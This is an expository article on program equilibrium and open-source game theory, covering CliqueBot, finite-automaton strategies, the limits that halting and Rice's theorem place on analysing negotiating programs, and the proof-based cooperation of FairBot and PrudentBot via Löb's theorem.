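# Analysable Simplicity and Expressive Power in Negotiating Strategies

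## What is a strategy that other players can read?

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player will do in every situation the game can produce. The standard theory treats this plan as private, so opponents see a player's actions and have to infer the rest. But if the strategy is a computer program, its owner can show the other side the source code before they interact. The other side can then read the code, run it, or try to prove something about what it will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such encounters open-source game theory, and they extend it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, observe that game theorists developed concepts such as the Nash equilibrium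 without mutual transparency in mind, so these concepts may matter less where AI agents have access to each other's source code.

Showing other players a strategy's code helps its owner only to the extent that they can draw conclusions from it, which is a reason to keep the code simple. But a program restricted to a simple form may be unable to distinguish between opponents or carry out a threat. How much this hurts a negotiator depends on the game.

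### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which individual incentives lead players away from a better joint outcome. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a doctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a choice between taking 1 for oneself (defecting) and giving 3 to the other player (cooperating). Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 (its own 1 plus the other's gift of 3) and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, even though both would get more if they both cooperated.

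The demand game is a simple model of bargaining. Two players each demand a share of 10 units without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. No single demand is always best. The best reply to a demand of 4 is 6, and the best reply to a demand of 7 is 3. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, whether the split is even or 9 to 1. Both players demanding all 10 is also an equilibrium, though it leaves them with nothing. The difficulty is that the game has too many stable outcomes and the players disagree about which is best, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the good outcome is unstable.

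### Games between programs

A program game starts from an ordinary game such as one of these two. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other program's text and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those actions. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, their actions are run(*p*, *q*) and run(*q*, *p*), where run(*p*, *q*) is the action that *p* outputs after reading *q*. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by replacing only its own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game whose moves are programs.

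The definition only makes sense if every program eventually produces an action. One way to ensure this is to use a programming language in which every program halts. Another, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions, is to count a program that never halts as having defected. The same note assumes that a program can read its own source code as well as its opponent's. This assumption is harmless because programs can be written to reproduce their own source code.

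The simplest programs ignore their input. Critch and his co-authors write out two of them, CooperateBot, which always returns "cooperate", and DefectBot, which always returns "defect". Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma because no opposing program can change what DefectBot does, and no reply to defection earns more than 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium. Letting players read each other's code adds stable outcomes but doesn't remove these old ones, so transparency alone does not guarantee cooperation.

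A program that uses its input can sustain cooperation. CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, character by character, and cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds this program in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004), and calls it the earliest cooperative program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

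Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player instead submits any program with a different text, the other player's CliqueBot defects. The deviating player then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 3, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

The argument holds whatever the new program does, which is also the scheme's weakness. If someone adds one space to a copy of CliqueBot where the computer ignores it, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, although both owners wanted to cooperate and wrote the same instructions. The table gives the payoffs for each pairing, with the row program's payoff first.

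| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | CliqueBot with an extra space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot with an extra space** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Oesterheld gives a similar case in the interview with Filan. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". A human reader would call these the same rule, but Filan points out that they behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. CliqueBot can be written in many ways, and each version is in equilibrium only with itself. Players who can talk beforehand may settle on one text, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years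 apart and for interactions more complicated than a single Prisoner's Dilemma, are unlikely to write the same one.

Most later authors have taken this as a reason to look for other approaches. Critch and colleagues cite an earlier verdict that the exact-copy test is too fragile for practical use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the early constructions brittle for the same reason. The best-known alternative is FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

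### What exact copies can achieve

Fragile as it is, the comparison of texts supports far more than cooperation in one game. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), proved a general theorem about it. The theorem uses the idea of a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies to them as well as possible. For player *i* it is

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s own actions of *i*'s payoff),

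where the others may randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because an opponent who always defects still leaves a player the 1 from its own defection. In the demand game it is 0, because an opponent who demands all 10 units leaves nothing.

Tennenholtz showed that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players could produce in the ordinary game, by definite or random choices, and that give every player at least its threat point. Economists call results of this form folk theorems. Earlier folk theorems covered games that the same players repeat many times, where the threat of future punishment deters players from deviating. With readable programs, the punishment can happen in a game that is played only once.

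The proof generalises CliqueBot by using one program that contains every player's part in the outcome to be sustained. The program also contains, for each player *i*, the strategies the others can use to hold *i* to its threat point. When it runs, the program looks up which player it is acting for and compares each of the other players' texts with its own. If player *i*'s text differs, it plays its share of the punishment against *i*. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. When everyone submits this program, the chosen outcome occurs. A player *i* who submits anything else is punished and gets at most *v*ᵢ, which is no more than it would get from the chosen outcome. Conversely, no program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can leave a player with less than 1, since that player could always have submitted DefectBot.

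Some equilibria that the theorem allows are far from fair. Suppose player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always does. Player 1 then averages 3.5, because it receives 3 every time and keeps its own 1 half the time, while player 2 averages 1.5. Both figures exceed 1, so a program that prescribes these roles and defects against any other text is in equilibrium with its copy. In the demand game, the same method sustains a split of 9 and 1. It also sustains a wasteful outcome in which each player demands 3 and the remaining 4 units go to nobody, because a player who asks for more faces a demand for all 10. That outcome would not be an equilibrium in the ordinary demand game, where either player could gain by raising its demand to 7. The theorem shows which outcomes readable programs can sustain but not which of them the players would choose, so players who disagree about the split will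 now disagree about which program to submit.

Tennenholtz obtained all of these results in a very weak programming language. It has assignments, if-then-else statements, comparisons and a command that carries out an action. It has no loops, so every program halts, and following each branch to its end is enough to check that a program always yields an action. Such programs are about as easy to analyse as programs can be, yet they reach every equilibrium payoff the theorem allows.

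This language is limiting when the opponent is a stranger. In a two-player game, a program written in it can only check whether the opponent's text is identical to its own. It has one response to an exact copy and one to everything else, so it treats a cooperative program with an extra space the same way as DefectBot. The language can express any agreement that the players have already reached word for word, but it has almost no expressive power for dealing with an opponent who wrote something different.

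### Strategies as small machines

In a repeated game, a player can respond to the opponent's past actions even if it can't read the opponent's code. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who must carry out their strategies with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has an action attached to it. After every round, a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's last action, so the machine's only memory is its current state.

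The smallest automaton has one state and does the same thing forever, so CooperateBot and DefectBot both have one-state versions. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states. It can be drawn as two circles, one marked "cooperate" and the other "defect", with the machine starting in the first. From either circle, an arrow labelled "opponent cooperated" leads to the cooperating state and an arrow labelled "opponent defected" leads to the defecting state. The grim trigger has the same states, the same start and the same arrows from the cooperating state, but both arrows from its defecting state lead back to that state. It therefore cooperates until the opponent first defects, and never cooperates again after that.

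Redrawing one arrow changes the results a good deal. Suppose an opponent plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the two machines take turns defecting, so each earns 4 and 0 alternately, an average of 2. Against the grim trigger, the opening defection leads both machines to defect in every round from the third on, so each averages 1 in the long run.

Anyone who has the two diagrams can work out such results in advance. A machine with *m* states and a machine with *n* states have only *m* × *n* combinations of states, so within that many rounds some combination must come up again, and from then on play repeats in a cycle. The long-run average payoff is the average over the cycle. The fixed number of states that makes this calculation possible also limits what the machine can do. Rubinstein gives the example of a strategy that punishes a defection for exactly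 three rounds and then returns to cooperation, which needs at least four states because the machine has to count the rounds of punishment.

### Short, analysable, responsive

The word "simple" can refer to several properties, and a strategy can have some of them without the others. A strategy is *short* if it takes little to write down or to carry out. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, measures this by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out the strategy. A strategy is *analysable* if the other player, with the means it has, can prove or compute some stated property of the strategy's behaviour, for example that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A strategy is *responsive* if its action depends on who the opponent is or what the opponent does.

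DefectBot is short and analysable but not responsive at all. CliqueBot is short and analysable, and responsive in the narrowest possible way. An automaton with a million states that cooperates in every one of them is long on paper, yet one look at the list of actions proves what it will do. (By Neyman's measure the strategy has size 1, since a single state would do the same job. The length of a text and the complexity of the behaviour it produces are different quantities.)

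It is also easy to write a short strategy that is hard to analyse. A program of two or three lines can pass the opponent's text through a cryptographic scrambling function and cooperate if the result begins with a zero. Running the program reveals what it does against one particular opponent. But proving a general statement about it, such as which kinds of opponent it will cooperate with, may be hopeless, because the scrambling destroys any connection between what the opponent does and how the program treats it. A strategy is therefore analysable only with respect to a given property and a given reader. The same example shows that responsiveness is worth little by itself, as does Oesterheld's example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". No sensible player would submit Oesterheld's program, even though it is short, easy to analyse and responsive.

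A useful negotiator needs to respond to the features of its opponent that matter, and to do so in a way that the opponent can verify. In a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, participants argued about whether an agent can do both. An agent that can modify itself might rewrite its own code to make it easier to inspect, so that other agents could trust it and cooperate with it. One participant asked what the agent would lose by doing this. An agent cannot always make an algorithm more legible and keep all of its abilities. If it reduced itself to a regular expression, a half-joking example from the exchange, it might be unable to handle a complicated situation, so limiting its own thinking in this way looked dangerous.

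A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. A classic theorem of computer science shows that regular expressions describe exactly the sets of texts that finite automata can recognise. A regular expression can test whether an opponent's code contains a certain word or matches a fixed string. It cannot test whether the brackets in a text of arbitrary length are properly nested, so it cannot parse most programming languages, let alone work out what a program will do. An agent that relied on regular expressions to read its opponents' code would therefore understand very little about them, though they could easily understand it.

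The same participant had a further worry. Legibility depends on the reader, so an agent that wants to be legible must know which methods the other side will use to analyse its code. If it gives up some abilities when it rewrites itself to suit one reader, it may lack the abilities it needs to suit the next. Others in the exchange disagreed, one of them arguing that only the routine that handles the deal has to be transparent. The worry still applies when the deal itself is complicated. But it also assumes that an agent becomes easier to analyse when it gives up abilities, and the scrambling program, which is hard to analyse despite being only a few lines long, is a reason to doubt that.

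## Are short programs easier to prove things about?

The scrambling program is hard to analyse by design, but computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, gives little reason to think that short programs are generally easy. The kind of memory a program can use matters much more than its length. Mathematicians have tried for years to analyse some one-line programs without success, while a laptop can check certain machines with thousands of states in less than a second.

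### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and any input and determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes a program's text and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is therefore wrong about whether *D* stops when given its own text.

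A negotiator cares more about what the other side will accept than about halting, and Rice's theorem extends the halting result to such questions. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. As Veldhuizen explains in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, no method can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does.

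An example from bargaining shows why. A negotiator faces a series of offers, each a whole number of units out of 10, and accepts or refuses each one. Its owner promises that it never accepts less than 4. Let *M* be any program that needs no input. SleeperBot accepts offers of 4 or more and refuses smaller ones, except that in round *n* it first runs *M* for *n* steps and accepts any offer if *M* has stopped by then. SleeperBot always answers, since *n* steps take a finite time, and it keeps the promise against every opponent if and only if *M* runs forever. A method that could check the promise for every negotiator would therefore solve the halting problem.

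These theorems rule out a single method that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A reader can still prove the promise for a particular negotiator, or use a checking tool that sometimes answers "don't know". A reader can also try one series of offers after another. Veldhuizen points out that this search will eventually find a violation if there is one, but having found none so far does not prove that the promise holds. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it matches another text, which is why CliqueBot can always complete its comparison.

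The owner can also make a program easier to check by ending it with a step that turns every acceptance of less than 4 into a refusal. To confirm that the program never accepts less than 4, a reader then only has to check that step, however obscure the rest may be. Veldhuizen describes a filter that works like this. The filter guarantees nothing else about the program, not even that it reaches its last step.

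### Five states and six

The argument so far doesn't depend on the size of *M*, so small programs might still be manageable. Very small Turing machines are a good test. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of instructions. For each state of the machine and each symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. With five states and the symbols 0 and 1, the table has ten entries, and researchers write it as a string of 34 characters.

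The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, asks for the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros and does eventually halt. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. After leaving out duplicates and irrelevant variants, they had 181,385,789 to settle, and they checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reported in February that STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had accepted the paper. Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine halts from a tape of zeros by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will.

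Hundreds of people, most of them without academic posts, reached this result through an online project. Since no universal method exists, they wrote deciders, programs that each determine whether machines in one family halt and leave other machines undecided. Thirteen machines remained undecided and needed individual proofs. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The formal proof for another, a program of 34 characters, is almost 7,000 lines long.

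With six states, the same approach runs into open mathematical problems. The best-known obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose table takes 41 characters to write. Its behaviour depends on a sequence of whole numbers that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. If a number n in the sequence is even, the next is 3n/2; if n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

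Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Halting would take more than two odd numbers for every even one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the sequence tends to get further from that threshold the longer it runs. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that the probability of halting is below 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. But this doesn't prove that halting is impossible, and the rule closely resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which has been open for decades.

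The question was still open in the autumn of 2026. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe Antihydra's halting as unknown. Their AI system reduced eleven more six-state machines to similar number problems but did not settle whether any of them halts. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once.

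Some much larger machines are easier to prove things about. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine whose table has more than a hundred times as many entries as Antihydra's. It halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so the machine never halts.

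In other cases, what a reader can prove about a program depends on which axioms they choose. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but this can't be proved from the theory's own axioms. The wiki's February report mentions a 372-state machine that stands in the same relation to Peano arithmetic, a weaker system.

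If *M* is Antihydra, SleeperBot is still a short program, but whether it keeps its owner's promise is an open problem in number theory. Contributors to the bbchallenge wiki have simulated every undecided six-state machine, including Antihydra, for 10¹³ steps without seeing any halt, so this SleeperBot accepts nothing below 4 in its first 10¹³ rounds. The promise is hard to prove only because it has no time limit, and an opponent who plans to stop bargaining within those rounds doesn't need the proof.

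### Thousands of states

You can't tell much about a Turing machine from its number of states, because its tape gives it unlimited memory. A finite automaton has no tape, so its states are its only memory, and a reader can go through them one by one. The table describes a small bargaining automaton. It starts in the state Firm, names its price, receives an offer and moves to the next state. If it enters Accept, it takes the offer just made and the bargaining ends.

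| State | Action | After an offer of 0–3 | After an offer of 4–5 | After an offer of 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** (start) | ask for 7 | Firm | Soft | Accept |
| **Soft** | ask for 5 | Firm | Accept | Accept |
| **Weary** | ask for 3 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Accept** | take the offer | – | – | – |

We can check that the automaton never accepts less than 4 by listing the states it can reach, then checking every entry that leads from one of them to Accept. From Firm it can stay in Firm or go to Soft or Accept. From Soft it can go only to Firm or Accept, so the list is complete. Firm accepts offers of 6 or more and Soft accepts offers of 4 or more, so the lowest offer the automaton can accept is 4. The Weary state would accept even an offer of 0, but no series of offers leads there.

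If a programmer changes one entry so that Soft moves to Weary after an offer of 0–3, the same check adds Weary to the list and finds a violation. It also yields the sequence of offers that produces the violation, which is 4, 0, 0. The automaton accepts the last offer, so the opponent keeps all 10 units.

An automaton with 5,000 states and 11 possible offers has at most 55,000 entries, and the check needs to follow each of them only once. A computer does this almost instantly, even though no person could take in the diagram. (The reader does need the diagram. Learning an unknown automaton from its moves alone can take far longer.)

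A computer can also decide whether two automata behave alike against every opponent. Suppose another owner submits a version with two states, Firm A and Firm B, in place of Firm. Both ask for 7, and the machine switches between them after every low offer. The method starts by grouping the states of both machines by their action. It then splits a group whenever some offer takes two of its members to different groups, and stops when no more splits are possible. Here Firm, Firm A and Firm B stay together, because each offer takes all three to the same group. The two starting states end up in the same group, so the machines are equivalent. According to Veldhuizen, the fastest method takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* states, so doubling the number of states little more than doubles the running time.

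For players who submit automata, this removes the fragility of CliqueBot. A player can offer to cooperate with every machine that behaves like their own, whatever names and duplicate states the other player used. However, the comparison needs a stronger program than a finite automaton, because the machines it compares can be any size.

### What a restricted language costs

An owner whose negotiator is written in a general-purpose language might rewrite it as an automaton so that others can check it, but the owner then has to do the work of proof that readers would otherwise have done. Veldhuizen considers restricted languages in which every program has some desired property, and proves that translating a program into such a language, by steps that provably preserve its behaviour, is at least as hard as proving the property for the original. If no method can decide the property in general,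 no automatic translator can translate every program that has it.

The translated program may also be much longer. A negotiator that repeats whatever its opponent did twenty rounds earlier takes a few lines in an ordinary language. As an automaton, it has to store the opponent's last twenty actions in its current state. Each action is either cooperate or defect, so it needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states.

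Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that the increase can be far larger than this. For any sufficiently restricted language and any computable function *f*, there is a general program of some length *n* whose behaviour the restricted language can express, but only in a program longer than *f*(*n*). This holds even if *f*(*n*) is a tower of *n* powers of ten. As an example, Veldhuizen mentions programs in the language C for which an equivalent regular expression needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as many characters.

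For a language in which every program halts, the argument is short:

1. Choose any computable function *f*. Write a general program *P* that works out its own length and calculates *N* = *f*(length of *P*).
2. *P* lists all the restricted programs of length *N* or less. Call them *Q*₁ to *Q*ₖ.
3. On input *i*, *P* runs *Q*ᵢ on *i* and outputs the result plus 1. On inputs above *k* it outputs 0.

*P* gives a different answer from *Q*₁ on input 1, from *Q*₂ on input 2, and so on, so no restricted program of length *N* or less behaves like *P*. A longer restricted program does, as long as the language can express a finite table, because it can store the *k* answers and output 0 for every other input. *P* stays short because it contains only the instructions for producing the answers.

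*P* always halts because all the programs it runs do, which the restricted language guarantees. But a reader has to know about that guarantee, since *P*'s text doesn't certify that it halts. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) attributes the saving in length to this. There is no limit to how much shorter a program can be when the proof that it halts lies outside its text than when the text itself must certify halting.

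No one would want to negotiate with *P*, and the theorem doesn't imply that useful strategies have the same problem. Tit-for-tat needs two states as an automaton and would gain nothing from a richer language. How much length matters in practice depends on the task, as Veldhuizen also notes. But where the effect occurs, the longer program is the one with a guarantee, so a player who insisted on short programs would be choosing versions that are harder to trust.

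### Programs that always halt

Some languages fall between automata and general programs. They offer more memory than an automaton and still guarantee that every program halts. A language can guarantee this by allowing a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins, or by attaching a step limit to each program. Such languages suit program games because every program in these games must eventually produce an action.

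A language with only fixed loops guarantees that programs halt, but it guarantees little else. SleeperBot can be written in such a language because it runs *M* for exactly *n* steps in round *n*. So no method can decide, for every program in the language, whether it ever accepts less than 4 units.

These languages also limit what players can find out about each other. Suppose one of them contained its own interpreter, a program that takes the texts of any two programs *p* and *q* in the language and returns run(*p*, *q*), the action of *p* against *q*. A programmer could then use it to write ContraryBot, which reads its opponent's text *q*, computes run(*q*, *q*), the action of *q* against its own copy, and does the opposite. Against its own copy, ContraryBot would have to cooperate if it defects and defect if it cooperates. In a general-purpose language there would be no contradiction, because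 ContraryBot would run forever without choosing an action. But every program in these languages halts, so none of them can contain its own interpreter.

*The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) gives the argument using numbers, replacing "do the opposite" with "add 1". The argument requires that the interpreter accept programs as ordinary data, and that the language be able to use the same text as both program and input and to alter the result. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009), for example, proves the impossibility for a simple notation that includes an instruction to duplicate the input.

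Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg showed in 2016 that the conditions matter by building a self-interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program halts. Each program's code carries a type, a label that restricts how other programs may use it, and the type rules can block the step in which a program receives its own code. Andrej Bauer, in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), then met their definition for a much weaker language, using a construction he called an abuse of the definition, and asked for a better one. Ding and Zhang considered interpreters for F-omega that receive untyped code and have to detect type errors themselves, and the impossibility holds again for that kind. Players who exchange source code are in the same position as these interpreters, because they receive plain text.

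A player confined to such a language can still use fixed loops to simulate any finite automaton for any given number of rounds, and it can run many of the programs in its own language. But it can't have a simulator that works for all of them. One remedy is to stop the simulation after a set number of steps and act without knowing the result. Programs that search for proofs about their opponent can limit the search in a similar way. The other remedy is to use a general-purpose language, in which the player can have an interpreter for every program in that language. But then the simulation may never end, and if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever choose an action.

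The table lists these trade-offs, from the most restricted class to the least. "Decide" means that one method gives the right answer for every program in the class.

| Class of programs | What a reader can decide | What the programs cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop-free programs that compare whole texts**, as in Tennenholtz's language | The program's action against every possible opponent | Recognise an opponent that behaves the same but has a different text |
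| **Finite automata** | Whether two automata behave alike, and the lowest offer that an automaton ever accepts | Count without limit, or check the nesting of brackets in a text of any length |
| **Programs with a step limit that depends on the length of the input** | That the program stops in time, and its action against a given opponent, but not the lowest offer it ever accepts | Run every program of the same class to the end |
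| **Programs with fixed loops** | That the program halts, and its action against a given opponent, but not the lowest offer it ever accepts | Interpret every program of the same class |
| **General-purpose programs** | Facts about the text, and what the program does within a given number of steps, but not whether it halts | Run every equal and still be sure of finishing |

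## Can a program that acts only on proofs respond to strangers?

CliqueBot recognises only its own text, and two programs that each begin by running the other never choose an action. FairBot avoids both problems by searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, analyses a FairBot that searches through proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can deal with programs because numbers can encode both programs and proofs. No computer can carry out an unlimited search, but assuming one keeps the logic simple, and programs with a limited search often behave the same way.

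A short proof shows that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof that it will and defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to predict because each program needs a proof about the other and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

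### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the axioms prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that the axioms then prove P itself. If □P stands for "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic" and ⊢ for "Peano arithmetic proves", the theorem reads:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove □P → P only for statements P that they already prove. This can be surprising, because anyone who accepts the axioms believes that whatever they prove is true, so □P → P seems safe for every P. But if the axioms proved, for example, that 0 = 1 is true if provable, then they would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

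The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then P." In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has a proof, because it is equivalent to Ψ. □Ψ has a proof too, because Peano arithmetic can verify any particular proof. Together these two give a proof of P, so □Ψ → □P.
2. The theorem assumes □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
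3. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so the first two steps have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives P.

Now suppose two programmers have each written a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain all that is needed to prove A and to prove B, and would therefore lead both programs to cooperate:

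⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and each player gets 3.

This argument doesn't depend on how the programmers wrote their code, so the two FairBots can be in different languages. They can even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues mention two FairBots that cooperate even though one adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other adds the axiom that it is inconsistent.

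The argument depends on which statement the programs try to prove. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses FairBot's rule and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. A proof that two CupodBots defect against each other would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem they do, and each gets 1. FairBot cooperates with its copy, although Critch and colleagues point out that CupodBot looks kinder because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

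As another route to the same result, the online post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* favours a rule under which a program cooperates if doing so would lead the opponent to cooperate. The proof then uses Payor's lemma, which doesn't need the self-referential sentence.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate and FairBot never gets 0. This holds against every opponent, including programs that nobody has written yet.

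Its weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could defect and get 4. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a second proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second proof may also use the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second requirement and PrudentBot defects against it.

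PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, but if it were inconsistent, it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and it can't rule out its own inconsistency. The extra axiom does rule it out, so FairBot passes the second test. The first test then leads to the same circular reasoning as between two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. By the same argument, PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

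Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend taking advantage of an opponent that always cooperates, which some readers may think a program shouldn't do. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This can be modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would leave DefectBots with fewer victims to exploit.

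### Computing what modal agents do

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, programs whose action depends only on what is provable about their opponent's actions. If X(Y) stands for "X cooperates with Y", their rules are:

- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) and □(Con → not X(DefectBot))

Con is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. *A primer on provability logic* describes the language as ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol, □. Other modal agents have other formulas, but every statement about the opponent must be inside a □, and it can describe only how the opponent acts toward the agent itself or toward certain simpler modal agents.

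This restriction removes CliqueBot from the language. Barasz and colleagues prove that if Peano arithmetic shows that two programs act alike against everyone, a modal agent must treat them alike. An added space in the opponent's code therefore makes no difference. A modal agent still responds to its opponents, because it distinguishes them by what they do.

The restriction also makes it possible to compute what two modal agents will do, even though their proof searches have no limit. The method assigns each program an action at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. At any level, □P counts as true if P holds at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □ statement counts as true there, even "0 = 1 has a proof". Each program's assigned action eventually stops changing as the levels rise, and that is its real action.

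When FairBot meets FairBot, both cooperate at level 0, because "there is a proof that the other cooperates" counts as true there. At level 1 that statement is true because the other cooperated at level 0, so each cooperates again. The same happens at every later level.

FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. At level 1 the statement that DefectBot provably cooperates is false, because DefectBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects from then on.

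PrudentBot takes one level longer to settle against CooperateBot. Its first test succeeds at every level. Its second test checks whether the statement "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is true at all lower levels. Because 0 = 1 counts as provable at level 0, the consistency condition is false there and the statement is true. From level 1 on, the condition is true but CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot, so the statement is false. The second test therefore succeeds at levels 0 and 1 and fails from level 2 on.

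| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| **FairBot** against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| **PrudentBot** against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
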